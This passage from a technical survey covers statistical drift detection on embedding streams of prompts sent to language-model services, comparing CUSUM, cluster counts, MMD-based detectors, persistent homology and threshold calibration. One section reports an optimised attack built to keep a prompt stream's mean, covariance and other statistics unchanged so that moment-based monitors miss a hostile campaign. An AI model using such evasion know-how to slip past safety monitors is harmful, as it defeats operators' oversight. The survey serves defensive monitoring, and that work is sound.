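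*Nautilus Compass* (2026), a drift detector for language-model agents, uses directions chosen by hand. It scores a text by the cosine similarity between its embedding and the embeddings of short "anchor" texts that describe behaviour. The developers also tried a model that processes the text and the anchor together, but it raised the AUC by only 0.0008 and took 36 times as long.

Without a direction to project onto, the operator detects a shift more slowly, and the delay grows with the dimension. If the mean shifts by three standard deviations along one axis of a 768-dimensional whitened space, the projection onto that axis also moves by 3 standard deviations. The squared distance adds up 768 squared coordinates, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so in an unchanged stream it averages 768 with a standard deviation of √(2 × 768), or about 39. The shift raises that average by 3² = 9, or 0.23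 standard deviations. For an ARL of 10 million, Siegmund's formula gives an average delay of about 4 prompts for the projection and about 440 for the squared distance.

These figures assume normal embeddings, for which the squared distance works better than projecting onto a guessed direction. A random direction in 768 dimensions typically captures 1/√768 of the shift, or 0.11 standard deviations, while the squared distance moves by 0.23. If squared distances vary six to eight times as much as they would for normal embeddings, as Ahnouch and Elaachak's results suggest, they move by only 0.03 or 0.04 standard deviations, and a random direction works better.

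*Change Detection in Multivariate Datastreams* (Alippi, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015) proves a general form of this result, called detectability loss. It covers detectors that monitor the log-likelihood of each observation under the old distribution. For normal data in d dimensions, this log-likelihood is a constant minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance, and its variance is d/2. When the distribution changes, the average log-likelihood shifts by at most the symmetric KL divergence, which is the sum of the KL divergences from old to new and from new to old. If that divergence is held fixed, the signal-to-noise ratio (the squared shift in the average divided by the variance) is at most a constant divided by d.

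The loss persists even when the old distribution is known exactly, so estimation error does not explain it. Alippi and colleagues also tested for it on wine and particle physics measurements, using changes the same size as a one-sigma shift in one dimension. The tests compared two windows of 500 observations, and their power to detect the change had almost halved by about ten dimensions.

The theorem assumes that the total size of the change stays constant as dimensions are added. Detection can become easier if each new dimension adds to the change. For example, a shift of 0.3 standard deviations in each of 768 whitened dimensions adds 69 to the squared distance, which is 1.8 times the standard deviation of the squared distance. How widely a typical change in prompts spreads across an embedding is an empirical question. Dropping dimensions helps if the change lies in those that remain. With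 50 dimensions, the three-sigma shift moves the squared distance by 0.9 standard deviations if it lies in the dimensions kept, but has no effect if it lies in a discarded direction.

### Counting prompts per cluster

Cluster counts can detect the growth in recipes that the distances miss. The operator divides the reference embeddings into clusters and tracks the share of new prompts that falls into each, which CUSUM can do one prompt at a time. Suppose a cluster normally receives a share p of the prompts, and the operator wants to detect a rise to q. The log-likelihood ratio is ln(q/p) for a prompt inside the cluster and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) for one outside. For a rise from 2% to 4%, each prompt inside adds 0.69 to the total and each one outside subtracts 0.02. The operator can monitor all the clusters by keeping a separate total for each, but this requires a slightly higher threshold.

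Other methods compare all the shares at once over a window. *Real-Time Nonparametric Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Settings* (2018) describes a sliding version of QuantTree, which divides the space into K cells with known probabilities π_i. It counts how many of the last W observations, y_i, fall into each cell and computes

χ² = sum over all cells of (y_i − Wπ_i)² / (Wπ_i)

The study used 16 equally likely cells and a window of 256. With these settings, the statistic averages about 15 in an unchanged stream, with a standard deviation of 5.5. If one cell's share doubles, the average rises by about 17.

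Fiddler, a company that sells monitoring software, built an early system of this type for text. Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, describe how it works. An algorithm called k-means divides the reference embeddings into a fixed number of clusters, each with its own centroid. The system assigns every new embedding to the nearest centroid and computes the share of each cluster. It then compares the new shares Q with the reference shares P by the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

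JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The divergence is 0 when the shares are identical. Gupta and colleagues proposed judging an encoder by its drift sensitivity, which is how strongly the divergence responds as the data move further from the reference set. They tested six ways of representing text on newsgroup posts, online comments and food reviews. They created drift in the posts and comments by changing the proportions of chosen categories, and for the reviews they compared later years with 2006 and 2007. They used 10 clusters and reduced every embedding to 300 numbers.

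Word2Vec, which represents single words without their context, did poorly throughout. BERT (an early language model) and TF-IDF (a weighted word count) did well in some cases and badly in others. Google's Universal Sentence Encoder and OpenAI's Ada-001 and Ada-002 encoders all did well, though none was consistently the best. Sensitivity improved little beyond 6 to 10 clusters and about 256 dimensions.

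Those numbers may not suit a monitor that looks for rare attacks. One of the tests drew 60% of the new posts from a single category. With ten equal clusters, a campaign that makes up 1% of the stream raises its cluster's share only from 10% to about 11%. Chance differences also push the divergence above zero, so a more responsive encoder is not necessarily a better detector. The study did not measure false alarms or detection delay.

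The company's 18 months of experience are more informative about daily use. One customer, an online design platform, monitored its users' search queries. Over two and a half months, the system compared each day's queries, 1.3 million in total, with a reference set of 500,000. In the fifth week the divergence rose and stayed high. Most of the rise came from a single cluster of gibberish and non-English queries, and the cause was a change in how the platform's own software processed them. A distance score doesn't show why an alarm occurred, and customers wanted to know, so Fiddler added sample texts and distinctive words for each cluster, along with a two-dimensional map of the embeddings.

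Cluster counts miss changes inside a cluster. They also miss novel prompts, because every prompt is counted in the nearest cluster, however far away that cluster is. A distance score would catch those prompts, which is a good reason to run both.

### Adding up vectors

A multivariate CUSUM accumulates the vectors. *Sequential Detection of Common Change in High-dimensional Data Stream* (2022) traces the idea to Woodall and Ncube, who in 1985 ran a two-sided CUSUM on every coordinate. An embedding with 768 coordinates needs 1,536 totals, so the threshold must be higher to keep false alarms rare. The three-sigma shift along one axis would still trigger an alarm after 5 or 6 prompts. If the same shift is spread evenly over all the axes, each coordinate moves by only 0.11 standard deviations and the advantage disappears.

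In 1988 Crosier proposed keeping one running vector S and shrinking it at every step. With whitened embeddings y_t, the rule is

C_t = ‖S_(t−1) + y_t‖
S_t = (S_(t−1) + y_t) × (1 − k/C_t) if C_t > k, and otherwise 0

It raises an alarm when the length of S_t reaches h. The shrinking serves as the tolerance. Ordinary departures point in all directions and largely cancel, while a lasting shift in any direction keeps pushing S_t the same way.

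The benefit comes from adding the embeddings before squaring. The statistic is the squared length of the sum of the last 25 whitened embeddings, divided by 25. In an unchanged stream it still averages 768 with a standard deviation of 39, but the three-sigma shift now raises the average by 25 × 9 = 225, or 5.7 standard deviations. If 25 squared distances are added up instead, the same shift raises the total by only 1.15 standard deviations. The next table compares the detection delays for this shift at an ARL of 10 million, assuming independent, normal embeddings.

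| Score | Average delay |
|---|---|
| Projection on the right direction | 4 prompts |
| Separate CUSUM on every axis, shift along one axis | 5 or 6 prompts |
| Squared length of the sum of 25 embeddings | about 25 prompts |
| Squared distance of each prompt | about 440 prompts |
| Projection on a random direction | about 1,700 prompts |

Another approach estimates the new distribution from a window of recent embeddings and uses the estimate in the log-likelihood ratio. Malinas and colleagues show that errors in the estimate subtract from the evidence per observation. In the simplest case, where only the mean is unknown, an estimate from n embeddings in 768 dimensions has an expected squared error of 768/n. The three-sigma shift has a squared length of 9, so the total tends to rise only if the window holds more than about 85 prompts from after the change.

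*HoloAegis* (2026), a guardrail, compares a fast moving average of conversation embeddings with a slow one, both rescaled to length 1, and raises an alert when 1 minus their cosine similarity passes a threshold. This needs no reference set, but it misses changes gradual enough for the slow average to keep up with the fast one. All methods based on average vectors also miss changes that leave the average unchanged. Kernel distances between whole distributions can detect these.

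### Choosing an encoder

In two newer comparisons, the choice of encoder mattered fairly little. *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-agent Systems* (2025) monitored simulated members of the US Congress, built from the real members' tweets, with four open encoders of 384 to 1,024 dimensions. The encoders ranked the shifts over time almost identically, with correlations above 0.99. *Unsupervised Text Segmentation via Kernel Change-Point Detection on Sentence Embeddings* (2026), which looks for changes of topic within documents, also found only modest differences between encoders.

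The choice of embedding makes a large difference when detecting single unusual texts. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) compared 33 combinations of encoder and pooling, which is how a model merges the vectors of individual tokens (words or parts of words) into one. On every dataset, the two best embeddings came from large language models. With one such model, the average AUC for detecting spam text messages was 0.91 when the embedding came from the last token and 0.79 when it averaged all tokens. In *TAD-Bench* (2025), a nearest-neighbour detector found spam emails better with the small encoder MiniLM than with BERT (0.97 against 0.77), but it found spam text messages better with BERT (0.57 against 0.35).

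These findings can be compatible. A change in topic moves many texts at once, and most modern encoders separate topics, whereas a single odd text may differ in a way that only some encoders capture. Some differences are hard to detect with any of them. In two datasets, Xiao and Fan treated positive film reviews as normal and negative ones as abnormal. Average AUCs ranged from 0.44 to 0.56 on IMDB reviews, and from 0.49 to 0.72 on SST2, a collection of single sentences from reviews. A campaign that differs from ordinary traffic in tone or intent, but not in topic, may be similarly hard to detect. None of these studies measured how long CUSUM takes to detect a change in prompts, so an operator should add known hostile prompts to ordinary traffic and compare encoders on the mixture.

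The deployed language model can also serve as the encoder. To avoid the biases of an outside encoder, Seegmiller and Preum did this in their study of WildChat by averaging the activations of the model's final layer. For a monitor, a separate encoder with a fixed version is safer, because every update to the deployed model changes its embeddings. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) examines the same problem in safety classifiers trained on a model's embeddings, where the usual assumption is that updates leave those embeddings nearly unchanged.

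### Text, windows and scaling

The operator must also decide which text to embed. The latest user message shows a change in requests most directly, but a message like "now do the same for the next one" means little without context. Embedding the whole conversation provides that context, but successive turns share most of their text, so their scores are strongly correlated. Long conversations may also exceed the encoder's limit, which is 512 tokens for BERT. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), a study of attacks over several turns, embeds both the prompt and the conversation, and measures how far each new prompt departs from the previous prompt and from the conversation so far. In either case, it makes sense to remove the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, because including it makes all embeddings more alike and an edit to it would look like drift.

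Rescaling embeddings to length 1 stops differences in length from dominating distances. In Ahnouch and Elaachak's tests on images, rescaling before whitening raised the detection AUC from 0.91 to 0.95 in one setting and lowered it from 0.90 to 0.85 in another.

Scoring each prompt separately is usually better than averaging over a window, since CUSUM already accumulates evidence. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) monitored single dialogues with a detector that averaged 20 values at a time and ignored its first 20 averages. The detector could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although the first planned change came at turn 34. A later analysis removed this limit by running CUSUM on the individual values.

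Finally, the operator standardises the scores. A few extreme prompts in the reference set can inflate the standard deviation and hide later shifts. The median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the scores from their own median, resist such outliers:

z = (score − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the denominator equal the standard deviation for normally distributed data. Suppose five reference scores are 0.50, 0.52, 0.53, 0.55 and 0.90. Their mean is 0.60 and their standard deviation is 0.17, so a new score of 0.60 looks average. Their median is 0.53 and their MAD is 0.02, so the same score is 2.4 scaled MADs above the median.

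This robustness can make the CUSUM total climb even when the stream hasn't changed, because CUSUM responds to the mean, and the mean of skewed scores lies above their median. In the example, the five reference scores average 2.4 after rescaling, so the total would climb with k = 0.5. To correct for this, the operator can cap extreme values of z and then subtract the average of the capped scores over a separate part of the reference set.

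## Which detectors compare whole distributions of embeddings?

Every score described so far reduces a prompt to one chosen feature, such as its cluster or its distance from the centroid, and misses changes that don't affect that feature. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) doesn't require choosing a feature because it measures the distance between two whole distributions. With the usual kernels, it is zero only when the distributions are identical. An operator can estimate it from two samples of embeddings, and several detectors update the estimate as prompts arrive.

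### The maximum mean discrepancy

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two embeddings are. The most common is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp( −‖x − y‖² / 2s² )

It equals 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and the bandwidth s sets how quickly it falls. Let x and x′ be independent draws from the old distribution, and y and y′ from the new one. Then

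MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where E stands for the average. The squared discrepancy is thus the average similarity among old prompts, plus that among new prompts, minus twice the similarity between old and new. If nothing has changed, the three averages are equal and cancel.

Suppose each embedding is a single number. Half the reference prompts lie at −1 and half at 1, and after the change half lie at −3 and half at 3. Both means are zero, so a detector that averages embeddings misses the change. With s = 1 the kernel gives:

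| Pairs | Similarities, each for half the pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Old with old | 1 (same point), 0.135 (2 apart) | 0.568 |
| New with new | 1 (same point), almost 0 (6 apart) | 0.500 |
| Old with new | 0.135 (2 apart), 0.0003 (4 apart) | 0.068 |

The squared MMD is 0.568 + 0.500 − 2 × 0.068, or about 0.93. Distance to the centroid would also reveal this change, since it rises from 1 to 3. But if the share of prompts at −1 grows from 50% to 90%, like the recipes in the earlier example, every prompt is still 1 away from the old centroid. Distance to the centroid misses this change, while MMD detects it, with a squared value of 0.28.

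Li, Xie and colleagues (2015), in *Scan B-Statistic for Kernel Change-Point Detection*, estimate it from n old and n new embeddings. They number the embeddings in each sample from 1 to n and replace each average in the formula with an average over pairs whose numbers differ. This avoids comparing an embedding with itself, which would inflate the result. The estimate then averages exactly zero in an unchanged stream, though single estimates fall above or below zero. The computation grows with n², so doubling n quadruples it.

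MMD can in principle detect any change in distribution, but it needs a large sample to detect a small share of hostile prompts. If only a share f of the prompts comes from the new distribution, the squared MMD is f² times what it would be if all of them did. In the worked case, a campaign that makes up 1% of the stream gives a squared MMD of 0.00009 instead of 0.93. The estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.2/n from chance alone, so the signal only equals the noise when n reaches about 13,000. A much larger reference set would halve the required n.

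### The bandwidth

The kernel's bandwidth, s, determines which changes the estimate can detect in practice. With s = 10 in the worked case, all four points look nearly alike and the squared MMD falls from 0.93 to 0.004. If s is very small, every prompt looks unlike every other and the estimate is mostly noise. The usual default, the median heuristic, sets s to roughly the median distance between pairs of embeddings.

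MMD can fail badly with its default bandwidth. *How fine a change can moments see?* (Kaleche, 2026) took windows of 200 embedded newsgroup posts, made them less diverse, and then restored their original mean and covariance exactly. MMD separated the altered windows from healthy ones with an AUC of 0.60 at the default bandwidth and 1.00 at a quarter of that bandwidth or less.

Kaleche replaced a small share of each window with a tight cluster of known radius and tried 24 bandwidths. The best bandwidth was usually close to the cluster's radius. Over 26 runs on newsgroup and news texts, its median was 1.12 times the radius, and the middle half of the runs fell between 1.01 and 1.52 times. An operator doesn't know the radius of the next campaign, but can run several bandwidths side by side, which Kaleche describes as a standard approach that takes little compute.

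Kaleche also proves a limit on tests that use moments, which are averages of products of the coordinates. The mean is first-order and the covariance second-order. For data scaled to lie between −1 and 1, a test needs moments of order at least ln(1/f) / (2ε) to distinguish a region of radius ε that holds a share f of the data from an empty one. For a cluster of radius 0.1 that holds 1% of the prompts, the minimum order is about 23. The limit does not apply to MMD with a Gaussian kernel, which isn't a moment test.

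In a harder trial, Kaleche optimised an attack to preserve the mean, the covariance, the local density and a fourth-order moment. Detectors based on those statistics dropped to AUCs of 0.61 to 0.64, while MMD with a well-chosen bandwidth stayed at 1.00, even after Kaleche added MMD to the attack's targets. This trial tested only one optimiser with one budget. The simpler attack also altered embeddings directly, whereas a real attacker has to find prompts that produce the required embeddings.

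### From a distance to a running detector

The Scan B-statistic of Li and colleagues is the most direct way to make MMD sequential. The operator draws N blocks of B embeddings from the reference set and keeps the latest B prompts as a test block. The detector estimates the squared MMD between the test block and each reference block, averages the N estimates, and divides the average by its standard deviation in an unchanged stream. It raises an alarm when the result exceeds a threshold calibrated to the desired ARL. Each new prompt replaces the oldest one in the test block, so only the similarities that involve new entries need computing.

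Li and colleagues describe this as a type of Shewhart chart. It tests each block without using evidence from earlier blocks, so the block length determines which changes it detects well. For example, if a campaign makes up 1% of the stream, a block of 50 prompts contains an average of only 0.5 prompts from it.

A detector can instead accumulate MMD evidence the way Page's rule accumulates log-likelihood ratios. Flynn and Yoo (2019), in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm*, take the new prompts two at a time, x₁ and x₂, and draw two reference prompts, y₁ and y₂. The update is

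v = k(x₁, x₂) + k(y₁, y₂) − k(x₁, y₂) − k(x₂, y₁) − δ
W = max(0, W + v)

The first four terms estimate MMD² from the smallest possible samples, and δ is the tolerance. The average step is −δ before the change and MMD² − δ after it, so the total tends to rise after any change whose MMD² exceeds δ.

The rule needs little memory or computation, but it is slow to detect changes. Flynn and Yoo illustrate it on normal data whose variance rises from 1 to 4 at observation 200. Ordinary CUSUM, which is given both distributions, raises an alarm at observation 212 with a threshold of 10, and kernel CUSUM raises one at 225 with δ = 1/40 and a threshold of 5. The gap between the methods is larger than these two runs suggest. Siegmund's approximation gives kernel CUSUM an ARL of only about 300 observations at these settings and an average delay of about 100. Ordinary CUSUM has an ARL of at least e¹⁰, or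 about 22,000.

Kernel CUSUM is slow to detect small shifts because it compares each prompt only with its partner. A block of n prompts contains about n²/2 possible pairs, and kernel CUSUM uses only n/2 of them. Adding up embeddings before squaring them was favoured for the same reason, since it uses all the pairs. For the 1% campaign in the worked case, the average step moves by about 0.0001 standard deviations, which gives a delay of billions of prompts by Lorden's formula.

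Wei and Xie (2022), in *Online Kernel CUSUM for Change-Point Detection*, combine the two ideas. At every step, their detector computes a Scan B-type statistic for each window length up to a maximum, divides each by its own standard deviation, and takes the largest. It searches over possible change points, as ordinary CUSUM does, but only as far back as the longest window. Wei and Xie report that this makes the detector more sensitive to small changes than Scan B. It can still miss a change too small to show up within the longest window.

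### Averages in place of stored prompts

All three detectors compare prompts pair by pair, but random Fourier features make this unnecessary. The operator draws m random vectors ω once, then replaces each embedding x with the cosines and sines of the m products ω·x, all divided by √m. The dot product of two such feature vectors approximates the Gaussian kernel similarity of the original embeddings, so the MMD between two samples is approximately the distance between their average feature vectors.

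In the worked case, the average of x stays at zero through the change. For ω = 1, however, the average of cos(ωx) falls from cos 1 = 0.54 to cos 3 = −0.99, so an average is now enough to detect the change.

*NEWMA* (2018) keeps two exponentially weighted averages of the feature vectors, one with a short memory and one with a long memory, and raises an alarm when the distance between them reaches a threshold. This approximates comparing recent prompts with older ones, without storing either. The guardrail HoloAegis does the same with the embeddings themselves, so it can miss changes that NEWMA detects. A longer memory requires no extra storage or computation. If each new prompt has a weight of 0.0001, the average is about as precise as a plain mean of 20,000 prompts. Computing the features is the slow step, and *Online Change Point Detection in Molecular Dynamics With Optical Random Features*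 (2020) does it on an optical processor.

*Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection* (Jiang and Bodenham, 2026) summarises two other methods that search over possible change points. Online RFF MMD compares averages of random features before and after candidate change points 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on prompts ago. MMDEW computes the discrepancy over windows whose sizes grow exponentially. In both, memory grows only with the logarithm of the stream's length, so a million prompts need about 20 windows.

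Jiang and Bodenham's own detector, from September 2026, adjusts its memory as it runs. With φ(x) for the feature vector of a prompt, it updates

M_t = λM_(t−1) + φ(x_t), W_t = λW_(t−1) + 1, average = M_t / W_t

The forgetting factor λ starts at 0.999, which corresponds to a memory of about 1,000 prompts. At each step the detector measures the squared distance between the newest feature vector and the average of the earlier ones, then moves λ in the direction that would have made this distance smaller. In a stable stream λ stays near 1. After a change λ drops, so older prompts lose weight faster.

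The detector raises an alarm when the squared length of the average leaves a band around its normal value. This squared length equals the average similarity among the remembered prompts. In the worked case, it starts at 0.57, dips to 0.30 when new prompts make up half the remembered weight, and settles at 0.50. If all the embeddings moved sideways together without changing the shape of their distribution, the squared length would dip and then return to 0.57. The detector would have to catch the change during the dip, and a slow enough move might produce no dip.

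| Detector | Memory | Work per new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Scan B | N reference blocks and one test block of B embeddings, with their similarities | About N × B similarities |
| Kernel CUSUM | One running total and one earlier prompt, plus the reference set | Four similarities for every two prompts |
| Online kernel CUSUM | As for Scan B, with B the longest window | About N × B similarities, then one statistic per window length |
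| NEWMA | Two averages of the features | m random features |
| Online RFF MMD | Grows with the logarithm of stream length | m random features, then a logarithmic number of comparisons |
| MMDEW | Grows with the logarithm of stream length | Grows with a power of that logarithm |
| Adaptive forgetting | Two feature vectors and a few numbers | m random features |

Jiang and Bodenham timed all of these except the 2019 kernel CUSUM on simulated streams of up to 200,000 observations. NEWMA and adaptive forgetting were fastest, followed by online RFF MMD and then MMDEW. Scan B and the online kernel CUSUM were by far the slowest.

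They also compared detection delays on simulated normal data in 20 dimensions. Each detector had a warm-up period of 50 observations and an average run length (ARL) of about 500, and the change came after observation 100. They left out Scan B and online kernel CUSUM because these need more reference data.

| | Adaptive forgetting | Online RFF MMD | MMDEW | NEWMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay, every mean rises by one sigma | 9 | 4 | 179 | 764 |
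| Delay, every variance falls to 0.3 | 13 | 25 | 671 | 861 |
| Delay, every variance rises to 2.5 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 808 |
| Runs with a false alarm before the change | 5–6% | 9–11% | 10–17% | 38–41% |

The bottom row shows that a detector can raise many early false alarms despite an ARL of about 500. If false alarms came at a constant rate, at most 18% of them would fall in the first 100 observations, but NEWMA produced twice as many. This happened because 50 observations were too few for it to settle. With 250, it detected moderate mean shifts about as fast as most of the others, in roughly ten observations or fewer. Jiang and Bodenham found no method that was best for every change, though theirs was the most consistent.

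They also tested four of the methods on 28 real series, such as exchange rates and passenger numbers, and theirs had the highest average score for locating changes (0.78, against 0.75 for MMDEW). For each method on each series, they used the settings that turned out to score best, which an operator can't know in advance. None of the data were text. At a service with 100,000 prompts a day, an ARL of 500 would mean 200 false alarms a day. A usable ARL would have to be higher, which would make the delays longer.

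### The shape of the cloud

Persistent homology compares the shapes of two clouds of points. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) describes a construction that links every two points within a distance ε of each other and then gradually increases ε. At first every point is a separate piece. As ε grows, pieces merge, and loops form and later fill in. A persistence diagram records the distance at which each piece or loop appears and the distance at which it disappears. In the worked case, the two groups merge at a distance of 2 before the change and 6 after it.

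*Persistent Homology for Distribution Drift Detection in LLM Embedding Streams* (Yang, ICML 2026) reports the first systematic test on streams of text embeddings. Yang designed three kinds of drift in which the centroid gives conventional detectors little information. Subtopic reweighting changes the mix of subtopics while keeping the centroid roughly in place, style perturbation changes the style of the texts, and geometric reorganisation rearranges the embeddings without moving the centroid. Yang compared eight topological features with six conventional baselines, using two datasets, two encoders and five random seeds.

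The best topological feature reached an AUC of 0.858 on geometric reorganisation, compared with 0.782 for the best baseline, MMD with a Gaussian kernel. This feature was the Wasserstein distance between the diagrams of separate pieces, which measures how far the recorded distances must move to turn one diagram into the other. The conventional methods did better on subtopic reweighting, and no method did more than moderately well on style.

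The result for reweighting makes sense because a persistence diagram records where the groups are but little about how many prompts each contains. If the share at −1 grows from 50% to 90%, the groups still merge at a distance of 2. Changes in the mix of topics are probably the most common drift in a prompt stream, so persistent homology is of limited use as the only detector.

Kaleche's tests also make the advantage on geometric reorganisation less certain. A smaller bandwidth took MMD from detecting almost nothing to perfect detection in those tests, and the same change might close Yang's gap of 0.076. The choice of topological summary mattered just as much. Summing the lifetimes of all the loops gave an AUC of 0.99, while a summary based on the most prominent loops gave 0.75. Computing a diagram took 4.6 milliseconds per window in Kaleche's tests, compared with 1.0 for MMD, and Yang's topological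 methods took 37 to 45 milliseconds.

An AUC over windows does not measure run length or delay. It also does not show how many drifted windows score above nearly all ordinary ones, which is what an alarm depends on. Kaleche's weaker summary had an AUC of 0.75 but caught none of the altered windows at a threshold that flagged 1% of healthy ones.

If the scores of ordinary and drifted windows follow normal distributions with equal spread, the AUC of 0.858 for Yang's best feature corresponds to a shift of roughly 1.5 sigma. With a threshold that one ordinary window in 10,000 exceeds, the feature would catch about 1.4% of drifted windows, so the average delay would be about 70 windows. Feeding the window scores to CUSUM at the same ARL would cut the delay to about seven windows, provided that the windows don't overlap.

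### Angular kernels

*High-Dimensional Robust Change-Point Detection via Angular Kernel Statistics* (Ray Choudhury and Xie, 2026) reports run lengths and delays, all from simulation. Its detector has no bandwidth to choose. For each coordinate, it checks whether one value, the anchor, lies between two others and records 1 or 0, so an extreme value has no more influence than a moderate one. If a coordinate's distribution has changed, anchors fall between an old and a new value more often than between two values from the same period. The detector averages this excess over all coordinates.

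The detector keeps only the latest ten embeddings, so its memory use and computation per prompt are constant. At each step, it tries every split into an earlier and a later part with at least two embeddings each, and uses the split with the largest discrepancy between the parts.

In simulated streams without a change, the average run length before a false alarm was between 486 and 543 observations. When a change came at observation 50, 7% to 12% of runs had already raised a false alarm. Average detection delays ranged from 2 to 432 observations. The table shows three of the five simulated changes. "Heavy-tailed" means that extreme values are so frequent that the distribution has no mean.

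| Change | 200 dimensions | 1,000 dimensions | 5,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of heavy-tailed data moves | 43 | 2 | 2 |
| Spread of heavy-tailed data doubles | 394 | 387 | 63 |
| 5% of coordinates shift by one sigma | 403 | 432 | 293 |

The delays range from 2 to about 400 because the window is short. Ten observations after a change, the window holds only embeddings from after it, so its two parts no longer differ. If the detector has not raised an alarm by then, the next one comes only by chance, which is why the longest delays are close to the average run length. A typical encoder has 384 or 768 dimensions, which is in the range where the detector usually failed to catch the two harder changes in time. Ray Choudhury and Xie did not test any rival methods on these streams.

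The detector also misses changes in how coordinates vary together. Suppose two coordinates each take the values −1 and 1 equally often, at first independently and later always with the same sign. Each coordinate's own distribution is unchanged, so the angular discrepancy stays at zero. MMD on the full embedding would detect this change, and if it compared the stream with a fixed reference set, as Scan B does, it would keep detecting the change for as long as it lasted.

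## How is the alarm threshold calibrated, and what upsets it in live traffic?

Siegmund's formula assumes normal scores with an exactly known mean and spread. In practice the operator has a reference set and can resample it, which works for scores of any distribution. The operator draws scores from the set at random, with replacement, and feeds them to CUSUM until the total reaches a trial threshold. The average number of draws over many runs estimates the ARL, and the operator adjusts the threshold until that average meets the target. A thousand runs at an ARL of 10 million take ten billion updates, which one machine can finish in minutes.

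Resampling never produces a score above the highest one in the reference set. This matters little for CUSUM, which adds up many moderate scores, but more for a Shewhart chart, which reacts only to extreme ones. For Shewhart charts, Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, mainly recommend fitting a distribution to the data and sampling from it.

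### How large the reference set must be

The mean of a reference set differs by chance from the true mean of the stream. Gandy and Kvaløy simulated CUSUM charts with a target ARL of 100 and a baseline estimated from 50 observations. More than a fifth of the charts had an ARL below 50.

Their remedy measures this error by resampling. The computer draws an imitation reference set from the real one and estimates the mean and spread from it. It then calculates the threshold that the imitation suggests and the one that scores from the real set would require with those estimates. The gap between the two shows how far a suggested threshold can fall short. After a thousand repeats, the operator raises the threshold enough to cover 90% of the gaps. In the simulations, about 90% of the adjusted charts reached the target ARL, and the delay in detecting a one-sigma shift grew only slightly.

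The error does more harm with the small tolerances and long run lengths that a busy prompt stream needs. If the estimated mean is 0.01 sigma too low, every ordinary score looks 0.01 sigma too high, which uses up a fifth of a 0.05 tolerance. The table shows the effect of errors in the mean only, calculated with Siegmund's formula for the earlier setting of k = 0.05 and h = 107, which should give an ARL of 10 million. In about one reference set in six, the estimated mean is at least one standard error too low.

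| Reference prompts | ARL if the mean is one standard error too low | Threshold that keeps the ARL at 10 million in 90% of cases | Delay for a 0.1-sigma shift at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 72,000 | 395 | 7,700 prompts |
| 10,000 | 1.8 million | 136 | 2,550 prompts |
| 100,000 | 5.7 million | 115 | 2,120 prompts |
| 3 million | 9.0 million | 108 | 1,990 prompts |

With 1,000 reference prompts, a service that receives a million prompts a day could get a false alarm every two hours instead of every ten days. The operator can prevent this by raising the threshold, but drift then takes nearly four times as long to detect as with 3 million reference prompts.

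### Thresholds for overlapping windows

Detectors such as Scan B compare the latest window of prompts with the reference set. Successive windows share all but one prompt, so if the first window passes the test, the second probably will too. With a fixed threshold, the chance of a false alarm is therefore highest at the first test and falls over the following ones, which makes an alarm soon after a restart weaker evidence of a change than the same alarm a week later.

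Cobb and colleagues keep the false-alarm rate constant by changing the threshold from test to test. For a window of W prompts, they set aside 2W − 1 random items from the reference set as an imitation stream and keep the rest as the reference. They repeat this many thousands of times. They set the first threshold so that only the desired share of first windows exceeds it. They then discard the imitation streams that exceeded it, set the second threshold from the second windows of the remaining streams, and so on. After W tests the threshold stops changing, because by then every prompt in a window has passed as many earlier tests as it can.

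They compared this method with Li and colleagues' thresholds for Scan B, which come from an approximation that is exact only for very high thresholds. The tests used 1,000 reference items, windows of 25 and target run lengths from 128 to 1,024. Scan B missed its target by an average of 25% for normally distributed data and 20% for points drawn uniformly from a square. On the square, the actual run length was about 30% too long at a target of 128 and about 30% too short at 1,024, so no single correction factor would have fixed it. The simulated thresholds came within about 1% of the target, and the detectors were equally sensitive at the same average run length. In a larger test on medical tissue scans, the actual average was 4,949 against a target of 5,000, but none of the tests used text.

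The method needs a lot of computation when the target ARL is long, because finding a level that one window in 5,000 exceeds takes far more than 5,000 simulations. Cobb and colleagues used 100,000, and at the same ratio an ARL of 10 million tests would need 200 million. An operator could instead test once every 1,000 prompts, which reduces the target to 10,000 tests and adds at most 1,000 prompts to the delay.

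### What an ARL promises

The ARL is an average, so a false alarm can come much sooner even when the threshold is perfectly calibrated. With an ARL of ten days and false alarms equally likely at every step, about half of all runs produce a false alarm within a week. Some newer detectors guarantee an ARL of at least 1/α, but that is also an average.

An operator who wants a 95% chance of going 30 days without a false alarm needs an ARL of 585 days. At a million prompts a day and k = 0.05, h must rise from 107 to about 148, which adds only 70 seconds to the detection delay for a 0.1-sigma shift. Gandy and Kvaløy's method can also target such a probability directly.

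In unusual cases, the average run length (ARL) is almost uninformative. *Practical Aspects of False Alarm Control for Change Point Detection* cites examples in which the ARL is infinite although the detector finds real changes in finite time. For example, if half of all normal streams never trigger an alarm, the ARL is infinite even if the other half trigger a false alarm within an hour.

Repeated batch tests have a similar problem. A daily test at the 5% level, with independent results, has a 51% chance of at least one false alarm within two weeks and a 79% chance within 30 days. *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a page in the documentation of the Python library glide, demonstrates this on a simulated chatbot whose true hallucination rate stayed at 28%, below the alarm limit of 30%. Computing a new confidence interval every week for 50 weeks gave four false alarms.

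The library's own monitor raised no false alarms. It uses a bound that remains valid however often the operator checks the results, and in this demonstration it had at most a 30% chance of ever raising a false alarm. That protection made it slow to detect a real increase. In a second simulation, the rate began to climb after week 15 and passed the limit in week 18, but the monitor didn't raise an alarm until week 38, when the rate was about 55%. It averages over the whole run, so the early good weeks delayed the alarm. CUSUM's reset avoids this delay, but a CUSUM that runs long enough will eventually raise a false alarm.

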